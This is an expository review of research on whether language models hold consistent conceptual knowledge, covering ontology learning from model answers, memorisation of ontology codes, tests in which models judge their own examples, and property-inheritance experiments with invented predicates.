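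| Rejecting a consequence of accepted statements | Every crocodile is a carnivore: yes. Every carnivore is a mammal: yes. Every crocodile is a mammal: no. | No |

Only the last row contains a logical contradiction, because it violates transitivity. The answer in the first row would be true in a world without crocodiles, eagles and the like, so finding that error takes some knowledge of animals.

The example also shows that a model may be right to reject a consequence. Crocodiles are not mammals, and the error is in the accepted statement about carnivores (Mistral 7B, from 2023, made this error). Magnini and colleagues handle such conflicts by treating every consequence of accepted statements as accepted, which here would change the model's correct "no" about crocodiles to a wrong "yes". They also keep only the first answer to any repeated question. With these two rules, the finished ontology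 contains no contradictions, even if the model's answers did.

In an earlier trial, Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi did count the contradictions (*Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*, 2024). They put 106 statements to each of five models dating from 2023 or earlier. The statements came from the deductive closures of five small ontologies, about animals, cells, football, family generations and universities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B never rejected a consequence of what they had accepted. Llama 2 7B did so once, Mistral 7B four times and Llama 2 13B six times. That makes 11 contradictions in 530 answers, or about 2%. The count includes replies that were neither true nor false, so a few of the 11 may be such replies.

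This figure probably understates the problem. Every statement in the trial was true according to the ontologies, so the trial could not reveal conflicts that start from an accepted falsehood, like the one about carnivores. Llama 2 7B's low count is uninformative because the model accepted nearly everything. It accepted 104 of the 106 statements, but when Magnini and colleagues tested every possible pair of concepts, it accepted virtually all of the pairs for football and universities, true or false.

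In the 2025 experiments, the wording of the questions greatly affected the results. The table gives results for Mixtral 8x7B, measured against the original ontologies. Recall is the share of true statements that the learned ontology implies, and precision is the share of its implied statements that are true. The longer instruction included a direction to answer "false" if unsure.

| Wording and instruction | Animals: recall | Animals: precision | Cells: recall | Cells: precision |
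|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal syntax, short instruction | 90% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| English, short instruction | 89% | 69% | 97% | 32% |
| Formal syntax, longer instruction | 74% | 64% | 32% | 51% |
| English, longer instruction | 23% | 100% | No links learned | No links learned |

One way of asking a model about a vocabulary of cell types produced an ontology in which every type was a kind of every other. Another way of asking the same model about the same vocabulary produced an empty ontology, so it is hard to treat either result as the model's conceptual knowledge of cells.

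The errors came mainly from the model's answers rather than the algorithm. When Magnini and colleagues replaced the model with a program that answered perfectly, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.89 and 1. With Mistral 7B answering, it was only 0.25 to 0.43 on nine excerpts from GALEN, a large medical ontology. The learned ontologies still matched the originals better than chance, but that is a weak standard. The scoring was also a little strict, since it marked "a carnivore eats some animal" as an error because the original ontology did not include it.

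### How well models remember published ontologies

If a model has memorised a published ontology, an ontology built from its answers might do little more than repeat the published one. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, tested for such memorisation by giving models the name of a concept and asking for its identifier. For example, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 in the Gene Ontology. Nobody can work out the identifier from the name, so a model must have memorised it to answer correctly.

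The four models tested were GPT-4 (June 2023), GPT-3.5 (June 2023), Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) and Pythia-12B (2023). GPT-4 did best, giving the right code for 37.5% of the concepts tested from ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases), 12.7% of those from the Gene Ontology, 1.3% of those from Uberon (an ontology of anatomy) and 0.7% of a sample from Wikidata. About 30% of its wrong answers on ICD-10 were codes that do not exist.

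Recall depended heavily on how often a concept's name and code appear together on the web. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the concepts into 50 groups by this frequency. Across the groups, the rank correlation between frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. They infer that the models learned the codes mostly from pages that mention them rather than from the ontologies. This seems plausible, though averaging over groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual concepts.

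They also asked the same questions repeatedly, leaving out GPT-4 to save money. They measured stability as 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1), where U is the number of different answers in M attempts. Ten repetitions with the randomness turned off were almost uninformative, because the models tended to repeat the same answer whether it was right or wrong. Varying the randomness or the language of the question was more informative. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, stability under these changes correlated with accuracy at 0.95 and 0.85. But models are both more accurate and more stable on common concepts, so these correlations don't show whether stability predicts accuracy among equally common concepts.

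A model can correctly classify a kidney as an organ without being able to recall the code for kidneys, so poor recall of identifiers does not imply that a model gets is-a links wrong. The study did not test those links. But the poor recall makes it unlikely that these models answered questions about hierarchies by looking up a memorised copy of the ontology.

### Conflicts among millions of statements

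More recent work also drops the fixed vocabulary. In 2024 Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini (2024) for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about each person, place or thing named in the replies, and so on. They collected 101 million statements about 2.9 million things, for about $3,500. They then had the model arrange 4,715 classes into a taxonomy by drafting the top levels and placing each class under the narrowest class that fitted. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B (2024), classified 64% of the subclass links as correct.

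A collection this large contains conflicts that nobody was testing for. The river Elbe appeared under several names, such as "Elbe River" and "River Elbe", and its length was 1,094 km in three entries and 1,091 km in two. Of 318,000 statements that one person was the spouse of another, only about 8,000 had a matching statement in the other direction.

A missing statement is not a contradiction, since the model may just not have mentioned the marriage. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined a similar collection from GPT-4.1 (2025), in which only 16% of spouse statements were matched by one from the other person's side. For 100 of the missing statements, they asked the model who the person's spouse was. It named the expected spouse in 9% of cases, gave no name in 13% and gave a wrong answer in the rest. Ghosh and colleagues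 conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not ask whether marriage works both ways. The model may have been unable to recall the fact when asked about the other person.

Recording a model's answers can also create conflicts that the model did not produce. A program that identifies things only by name will mix facts about the city of Munich with facts about the film *Munich*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, reduce this problem by attaching a short description to every entry. Their collection, drawn from GPT-5.1 (2025), has 38.4 million statements and 66,523 classes. In a hand check of 100 cases where the program had treated two different names as referring to the same thing, 91 were right.

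But the method handles classes less carefully than individual things. It assumes that a class name rarely has two meanings, so once a name is in the collection, every later use of it goes to the same entry. Köhler and Neuhaus's "cow" example suggests that this assumption is risky for concepts.

In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), evaluators of ontologies built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers complained of badly organised hierarchies and repeated concepts, such as the singular and plural of one word entered separately. If two entries for one concept have incompatible parents, a program that treats them as different concepts will not detect the contradiction.

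### How much depends on the questioner

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, measured how much such a collection changes when it is rebuilt. They questioned GPT-4.1 mini (2025) about ancient Babylon ten times, with identical settings and randomness set to zero. Each run produced about 1,700 named things, but on average only a third of the names that appeared in either of two runs appeared in both. When near-synonyms were counted as matches, about 58% of the names in one run had a counterpart in another. Starting from a different person or object made little further difference, but changing the language or the model made a large difference.

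Some models never finished. Llama 4 Scout (2025) was still running after 96 hours and had named 440,000 things, most of them apparently invented or irrelevant, while Llama 3.3 70B (2024) stopped after 737. Counting the contradictions in both collections would not show which model is more consistent, because the models would have answered quite different questions. Even the number of contradictions per statement would depend on how much of each collection covered subjects on which the model had little knowledge.

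Comparing models fairly requires asking them all the same questions, which brings back the limits of a prepared test. Researchers could combine the two designs by using open-ended questions to find conflicts that nobody had thought of, then testing other models for those conflicts with fixed questions in several wordings. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a tool that makes the first step easier by building a collection of answers from any model on any topic. The paper treats this collection as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since a different prompt might bring out more.

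## Tests in which a model judges its own examples

A test with fixed questions usually requires someone to decide the correct answers in advance. A generate-then-judge test avoids this, because the model gives an example of a concept and later judges whether that example fits. If the model rejects its own example, it made a mistake at one of the two steps.

This constructed example uses slant rhyme, which pairs words with similar but not identical sounds.

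1. The researcher asks for a slant rhyme, and the model offers "worm" and "swarm".
2. In a new conversation, the researcher asks whether "worm" and "swarm" form a slant rhyme.
3. Yes counts as consistent and no counts as a contradiction.
4. The researcher then asks for a pair that is not a slant rhyme. The model offers "cat" and "hat", which rhyme perfectly, and this time the consistent verdict is no.

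*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o (2024) correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use one. The model then correctly judged that the words didn't rhyme.

In the other case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. The model answered that the two people were third cousins, which is correct because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins. It then wrongly graded that answer as incorrect.

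### Why exams might not work for models

The test is part of a broader argument about exams. Developers often evaluate language models on exams written for people, such as the American Advanced Placement tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will expose the error.

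They make this precise by defining an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every relevant piece of text valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.)

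An exam is therefore a valid test of models if they misunderstand concepts only in ways that people also do.

The argument depends on finding a real keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people.

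The 2025 paper partly anticipates this objection. It accepts that a keystone may need more than a definition, and reports a simulation in which models also had to classify some examples correctly. Their performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. But if passing meant getting all ten right, the standard was demanding, because a model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about 60% of the time.

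### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and 11 were psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model defined every concept and then did three kinds of task with it:

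- classifying, or deciding whether a given text was an example;
- generating an example that met extra conditions;
- editing a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). For the concepts they had defined correctly, the paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

These three rates are on different scales. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the paper doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing scores 1. A rate of 0.55 means about 27.5% of answers were wrong. The paper does not double the other two rates, so the models actually failed more often at generating and editing than at classifying. The LessWrong post calls the doubling confusing, but it halves all three rates and so gives failure rates of 20% for generating and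 editing instead of 40%.

The table shows the share of wrong answers without doubling. Each domain's figure is an average over the seven models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27% | 21% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Generating | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

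The extra conditions in the game theory tasks may explain much of the high failure rate for generating examples. One task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). A person could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake in such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. The overall rate for editing also depends mainly on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples.

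Models also classified psychological biases in 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. The correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the majority has not necessarily misunderstood the concept.

Grading the definitions also required judgment, and the researchers did it themselves. If they were lenient, some of the apparent gap between defining and using a concept would come from counting slightly wrong definitions as correct.

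The biggest weakness is the lack of a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues write that the failures are irreconcilable with how any person would understand a concept, but they did not measure how well people do on the tasks that involve using a concept. To answer the worry that these tasks are too hard, they offer selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples are good evidence that some failures are strange, but not that a failure rate of 27.5% or 40% is strange. The LessWrong post offers a guess that people would fail less often than the models, but also calls for a measured baseline. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to people who had defined the concept correctly.

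### Disagreeing with itself

A model that misuses a concept might misunderstand it consistently, like the person with the eight-syllable line, or might apply it differently each time. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues tested the seven models and two others from OpenAI, o1-mini (2024) and o3-mini (2025). Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged all 320 in separate queries.

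They also ran an automated test on a wider range of subjects. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, they had it write five related questions and answer them. The model then wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error and graded both versions. Rejecting the original answer or accepting the altered one counted as a failure.

The paper doubles the results of both tests, for overall scores of 0.22 on the first, which it calls incoherence, and 0.62 on the second. The table shows the shares before doubling.

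| Model | Own examples and non-examples misjudged | Failures in grading own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini (2024) | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B (2024) | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024–25) | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 1.5% | 33% |
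| Overall | 11% | 31% |

The two models with the lowest incoherence, o3-mini (0.03 on the paper's scale) and DeepSeek R1 (0.04), are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The six models that are not reasoning models misjudged an average of 15% of their own examples, mostly because of GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61). The other four averaged about 7%, slightly better than the third reasoning model, o1-mini. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 are a closer comparison because they share the same underlying model. R1 misjudged 2% of its examples, while V3, which is not a reasoning model, misjudged 6.5%. This suggests that reasoning helps a model judge its own examples consistently, although the two versions also differ in other training.

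DeepSeek R1 was consistent when judging its own examples, but it was no better than V3 at using concepts. It failed 52% of the editing tasks, against 36% for V3, and the two were about equal on the generation tasks. According to the LessWrong post, reasoning models also did no better on the automated test, and the reason is an open question. Reasoning models may apply a misunderstanding more consistently, or they may be better at planting subtle errors, which would make their altered answers harder to grade.

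Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged 52% of its own game-theory examples and non-examples, and GPT-4o misjudged 44%, so neither did much better than random guessing. A model that always answered yes would also misjudge half, because it would accept all of its non-examples. The published results do not separate mistakes on examples from mistakes on non-examples, so it is unclear whether these two models were guessing or strongly favored one answer.

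### When the judge is wrong

Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure rate in the automated test a lower bound on the rate of potemkin understanding. If a model rejects its own answer, they argue, either the answer or the judgment was wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. The test misses every case in which the model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate should be higher.

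The first step of this argument holds even when the judge errs, as in the case of the third cousins. If a question has a definite answer, a model that gives an answer and then rejects it has made at least one mistake. But the rate is a lower bound on mistakes in answering and judging combined, not on wrong answers alone. If all the mistakes were in the verdicts, someone who used the model only to answer questions would never see one.

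The next inference, from a mistake to a misunderstanding of the concept, is weaker. The grading prompt required answers to be completely correct, including their reasoning, so a model could reject a right answer because its explanation was imprecise. The model's verdicts may also be partly random. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that the scores language models give as judges vary between runs and in the worst case are almost arbitrary.

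Tests that ask a model to plant errors in answers can also give misleading results. The model may try to plant an error but produce an answer that is still correct. If it then rightly accepts that answer, the test counts this as a failure. The model may also miss a subtle error it planted because it checked carelessly, not because it misunderstood the concept. A model that got better at hiding errors, but no better at finding them, would therefore appear to understand less.

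The automated results are therefore good evidence that these models often disagreed with their own work, but they don't establish a minimum rate of conceptual misunderstanding. Even if the argument for a minimum were sound, the minimum would be 31% of verdicts, not the 62% that a reader might infer from the paper's scaled figure.

### Six tests of examples and properties

Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig applied the approach to newer models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and seven models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They also tested versions of DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large that the paper doesn't date. The concepts came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model itself named the concept that each benchmark question relied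 on. This gave 491 concepts and 3,951 scored trials.

Six of the study's twelve tests involve rewritten exam questions or explanations of answers. The other six are about examples, attributes and properties, so they are the most similar to the questions about hierarchies.

| Test | What the model writes | What it must later judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid example | An unusual example of the concept | Is this a valid example? |
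| Invalid example | Something that is clearly not an example | Is this an invalid example? |
| True attributes | An example with attributes that it has | Is the example valid, and does it have all of these attributes? |
| Wrong attributes | An example with at least one attribute that it lacks | Does the example fail to have all of these attributes? |
| True examples | A list of examples | Are all of these valid examples? |
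| Properties | A list of properties that the concept reliably has | Could all of these be properties that the concept reliably has? |

For instance, a model might offer Mount Etna as an example of a volcano and list "currently active" and "located on an island" as attributes. For the wrong-attributes test, it might add "in Spain".

The next table gives chance-corrected scores (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

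| Test | All ten models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid example | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Invalid example | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.44 |
| True attributes | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Wrong attributes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| True examples | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Properties | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Each model averaged only about 33 trials per test, so small differences mean little. For example, the standard errors for listing true examples are 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.13 for GPT-5.2, too large to rank the two models. The negative scores are less likely to be due to chance. Mistral Large's score of −0.44 means it agreed only 28% of the time that its invalid examples were invalid.

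Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.48 on true examples and −0.23 on true attributes, so it rejected about 74% of its own lists of examples and 61% of its own lists of attributes. But it scored 1.00 on wrong attributes, meaning that it always found fault with the lists in which it had deliberately included an error. These results fit a model that is quick to find fault with anything, rather than one with no stable idea of the concepts, because it still rejected bad attribute lists more often than good ones.

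A strict judge can easily find objections when the material is vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then judged that it did not have all the listed attributes. A careful person might also hesitate to call the line "strategically important".

Listing true examples had the lowest overall score, perhaps partly because a single doubtful item makes the whole list fail, just as one mismatched answer makes a question cluster inconsistent. A model with an independent 2.2% chance of rejecting each of ten examples would reject 20% of its lists and score 0.60, which matches the overall score.

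The instructions for this test also contain a mistake. They ask for examples in an is-a relation to the concept, but one sample output gives "rose, sunflower, daisy" as examples of "tulip". A model that copied this pattern would list other members of the same broader category, then correctly deny that they were examples of the concept. Another sample lists Harvard and MIT as Boston universities, although their main campuses are in nearby Cambridge. The published scores don't show how often models followed these samples, but the prompt would need correcting before 0.60 could be treated as a measure of conceptual inconsistency.

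Random variation explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 trials from across the twelve tests five times each. On average, 92.3% of a trial's runs matched its most common result, compared with about 69% for coin tosses. The average was 87.6% for trials whose most common result was a contradiction.

The researchers excluded a trial if the model could not name a concept or, for multiple-choice benchmarks, had answered the original question incorrectly, so the scores measure consistency on questions that the models could mostly answer. Consistency also did not guarantee accuracy, since the more consistent models repeated more of a set of known clinical mistakes.

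### How saying yes can look like consistency

The consistent answer is yes in all six tests, so a model that always answered yes would score a perfect 1.00. A model that answered yes with probability y, regardless of the examples, would score 2y − 1, or 0.80 if it answered yes 90% of the time. Correcting for chance doesn't prevent this, because the correction is based on the assumption that a model with no information answers yes only half the time.

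Across the six tests, the ten models agreed with themselves in about 89% of trials on average. The totals alone cannot show how much of this agreement came from the models recognising their own examples and how much came from a habit of agreeing. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this "endorsement bias" from consistency needs more work.

The models did not say yes to everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of its own lists of examples. In another test, models wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later judged whether the reasoning was incomplete. Yes was the consistent answer there too, but they gave it only 46% of the time. A milder tendency to agree could still raise the scores, and more for some models than for others.

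A model that always says yes would still appear consistent on a test with both valid and invalid examples, because the question changes with the example. The invalid-example test asks whether the text is *invalid*, so yes is again the consistent answer. The 2025 test was better designed in this respect because it had equal numbers of examples and non-examples and asked the same question about both. A model that always said yes would have scored no better than chance.

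The change in the questions may explain why GPT-4o was the least coherent of nine models in 2025 but came close to a perfect score on several of the six tests in the 2026 study. However, the concepts were also different, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. A researcher could test the first explanation by asking GPT-4o whether each of the invalid examples from the 2026 study is *valid*. If it often answered yes, its high scores would be partly due to a tendency to agree.

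### The gap between producing and accepting

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, describe the general problem as a gap between a model's role as a generator, which produces answers, and its role as a validator, which judges whether a given answer is correct. The gap also appears outside conceptual knowledge. In one of their examples, the instruction was to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a high probability to a short email with too few placeholders, but rejected that email as a validator.

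Generate-then-judge tests detect this gap only when a model produces something and then rejects it. They miss correct answers that a model may recognise but almost never produces. A model asked to name a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although it may accept both.

When a model rejects its own example, there is no general reason to trust the verdict over the example, even though checking an answer often seems easier than finding one. The validator was more reliable than the generator on the tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues chose to study. But *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, by Oh, Kim and colleagues, found that four older models did worse at evaluating answers to trivia questions than at answering them.

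A model also shouldn't give an answer the same probability in both roles. There are seven noble gases, so a generator that chose evenly among them would name each one about 14% of the time, while a perfect validator would accept each with a probability near 100%. The difference is larger for a correct answer that has a more common synonym. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both mean a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but people use the first much more often. A generator may therefore give a correct answer a low probability only because people rarely use it.

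Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for a *wrong* answer. For a possible answer y:

- V is the probability that the model accepts y as correct;
- G is the probability that it produces y when asked for a correct answer;
- W is the probability that it produces y when asked for an incorrect answer.

Imagine an ideal agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when asked for a right one, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that it says y when asked for a right answer and believing y to be right, and b the probability that it says y when asked for a wrong answer and believing y to be wrong. Then G = V × a and W = (1 − V) × b. Dividing one by the other gives

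V/(1 − V) = (G/W) × (b/a).

If how readily the agent says y depends only on how common y is, then a and b are equal and the last term disappears. Suppose that the agent is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas and 90% sure that oganesson is, but says "helium" much more readily. With invented values for a and b:

| Answer | a and b | G | W | G/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 9 |
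| Oganesson | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 9 |

The agent is 15 times as likely to produce "helium" as "oganesson", but the ratio G/W is 9 for both, which matches the odds of 90% to 10%. Comparing only G would have wrongly suggested that the agent doubted oganesson.

Rodriguez and colleagues stress that real language models are not ideal agents, and a model may respond oddly when asked for a wrong answer. Treating a and b as equal is also doubtful here. There are only seven noble gases but many things that aren't, so any one name is less likely to come up as a deliberately wrong answer. This matters less if b/a is about the same for every possible answer to a question, because the order of the answers then stays the same. Rodriguez and colleagues' training method for narrowing the gap relies only on that order.

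## Experiments on how models pass properties from category to member

A model can correctly answer that robins have wings because its training text contained that fact many times, without inferring it from robins being birds. Psychologists have a similar problem when they study people, and often solve it by asking about a property nobody has heard of, called a blank predicate. For example, someone who is told that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are too can't recall the answer, and has to rely on how robins relate to birds. Researchers now use blank predicates with language models for the same reason.

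These experiments mostly concern the rule of property inheritance. The property clusters in the IBM question sets tested this rule with real properties, so a model might have answered from memory.

### Invented animals with real properties

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), an early version of the idea, invented the animals rather than the properties. It tested 22 models from the BERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/GPT-J families, which date from 2018 to 2021. The table shows the models' average accuracy on each test, with a constructed example.

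| Test | Introduction | Statements compared | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fact | None | An eagle can fly. A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Inheritance | A wug is an eagle (or a penguin). | A wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Inheritance, distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is an eagle. | A wug can fly. A dax can fly. | 59.2% |
| Inheritance, distraction in the middle | A wug is an eagle. A dax is a penguin. | A wug can fly. A dax can fly. | 47.2% |

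Misra and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to "can fly" in the two cases, rather than asking it a question, and marked the model correct if the probability was higher for the right animal. Guessing would score 50%. The animal tests had about 13,900 pairs each.

Adding one distracting sentence removed most of the models' apparent success, and its position mattered. A rule of always giving the property to the animal mentioned last would score 100% when the distraction came first and 0% when it came in the middle, for an average of 50%. The 22 models averaged 53.2% over the two positions. Overall, they did little better than this rule, which ignores what kind of animal a wug is, though this doesn't mean they all followed it.

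The larger models in the GPT families did worse when the distraction came in the middle. GPT-J (2021), which has 6 billion parameters, scored 26.2 points below chance even on items where it had the basic fact right, so it chose the wrong animal about three-quarters of the time. GPT-3 (2020) also scored below chance in a smaller trial. Misra and colleagues gave the models no instructions or worked examples and did not test whether the extra sentence distracts people.

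The models were also inconsistent between tests. When a model got a basic fact wrong, for instance by rating a flying penguin as more likely than a flying eagle, it still passed the matching inheritance test 41.3% of the time. Misra and colleagues call these successes spurious, because the model lacked the fact it was supposed to pass on. The averages imply a pass rate of roughly 82% when the model got the basic fact right, so having the fact did matter.

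### Similar members and similar outsiders

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra reversed this design in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024, revised 2025) by giving real categories an invented property. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (2023), Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024), and the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Gemma 2 (2024).

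A model could answer the robin question correctly by using the fact that robins are birds, or by relying on the close similarity between robins and birds in general. The psychologist Steven Sloman had found that such similarity also influences people. To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues needed similar and dissimilar members of each category, and similar and dissimilar non-members. They started with 2,016 true pairs, such as toy and doll, and added the same number of false pairs, half using the non-members most similar to the category and half using the least similar.

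They did this with two measures of similarity, which gave 4,032 pairs each. One, based on word senses, reflects the contexts in which words appear in text. The other, SPoSE, comes from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

Neither measure fully matches the hierarchy. SPoSE gives an eagle a similarity of 0.95 to the category "bird", but it gives a bee 0.92, more than a pelican (0.90) or a penguin (0.82). On the word-sense measure, a headlight is closer to "vehicle" (0.82) than a sled (0.70) or a hot-air balloon (0.59). A model that relied on similarity would therefore tend to fail to apply a property of birds to penguins, which are atypical birds, and wrongly apply it to bees, which are similar to birds but aren't birds.

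For each model, the table gives the share of pairs it got right and the rank correlation between its probability of answering yes and the similarity of the pair.

| Model | Correct, word-sense pairs | Correct, SPoSE pairs | Correlation, word-sense | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (2023) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
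| Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The models usually favoured yes for true members of a category, even dissimilar ones, and no for outsiders. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which on average favoured yes for the similar outsiders selected using SPoSE. A control test stated one invented property and asked about another, for example stating that birds are daxable and asking whether robins "have feps". The four models correctly favoured no in 83% to 98% of these cases, so they were not simply favouring yes for any pair of similar animals.

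The correlations are hard to interpret as evidence that models rely on similarity, because real members are usually more similar to their category than outsiders are. If the similar outsiders were exactly as close to the category as the members, and the dissimilar outsiders were all further away, a model that answered purely from the hierarchy would still show a correlation of about 0.43. That is as high as any of the word-sense figures, though well below the SPoSE ones.

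Better evidence comes from looking at members and outsiders separately. Within each group, the models gave "yes" a higher probability for more similar pairs. The SPoSE column of correct answers supports the same conclusion. Both sets contain the same true pairs, so the lower scores on the SPoSE set must come from the outsiders. A drop of 4 to 7 points over the whole set means that the rate at which the models wrongly granted the property was roughly 8 to 14 percentage points higher for SPoSE outsiders than for word-sense outsiders.

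A model breaks the inheritance rule and contradicts itself if it accepts that all birds are daxable and that penguins are birds but denies that penguins are daxable. The other error, saying that bees are daxable, is an unsupported guess but not a contradiction, because bees could be daxable too. The accuracy scores also do not measure whether a model accepted that a penguin is a bird, whereas the IBM property clusters included questions about category membership as well as the property.

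Similarity could also explain failures of the other rules. In an invented example, a model accepts an is-a link whenever the similarity of two concepts is above 0.7. Penguin and bird have a similarity of 0.8, bird and animal 0.8, and penguin and animal 0.6. The model will accept that penguins are birds and that birds are animals, but deny that penguins are animals, which breaks transitivity. Because the usual similarity measures are symmetric, it will also accept that every bird is a penguin, which breaks strict inclusion. Real models clearly don't work this crudely, but even partial reliance on similarity would push answers towards these errors, especially for atypical members and long chains.

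These results cover concrete objects such as toys, vehicles and animals. Professions, diseases and legal categories might behave differently.

### Whether "birds" means all birds

The question about daxable birds could make the models look less logical than they are. "Birds are daxable" is a generic, a statement about a kind that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". Someone could therefore reasonably accept it and still doubt that penguins are daxable.

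Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested whether models treat generics this way. They told the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL (2025), which accept both text and images, that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, such as having the T9 hormone. They then asked whether a particular bear, either "my bear" or one in a picture, had it. Across 100 categories, both models were most likely to say yes after "all", less likely after the generic and least likely after "some". After generics, the models were less likely to say yes about objects than about animals.

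Some of the refusals in the earlier experiment may therefore be reasonable interpretations of the premise rather than failures of inheritance. This could not explain why the models attributed properties to similar non-members, but it could explain some of the effect of similarity among members, since atypical members are more likely to be exceptions. Repeating the experiment with "all birds are daxable" would show how much of the effect remains.

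The main experiment required models that handle "all" correctly, and many of those tested did not. Padmanabhan and colleagues first gave ten vision-language models simple problems, such as whether all of the blocks on a table are red if there are 20 blocks and 20 of them are red. A large share of the models did no better than chance when the right answer was yes, especially when the problem was in text alone. Only the two Qwen3-VL models were close to perfect throughout, so the main experiment used only those two.

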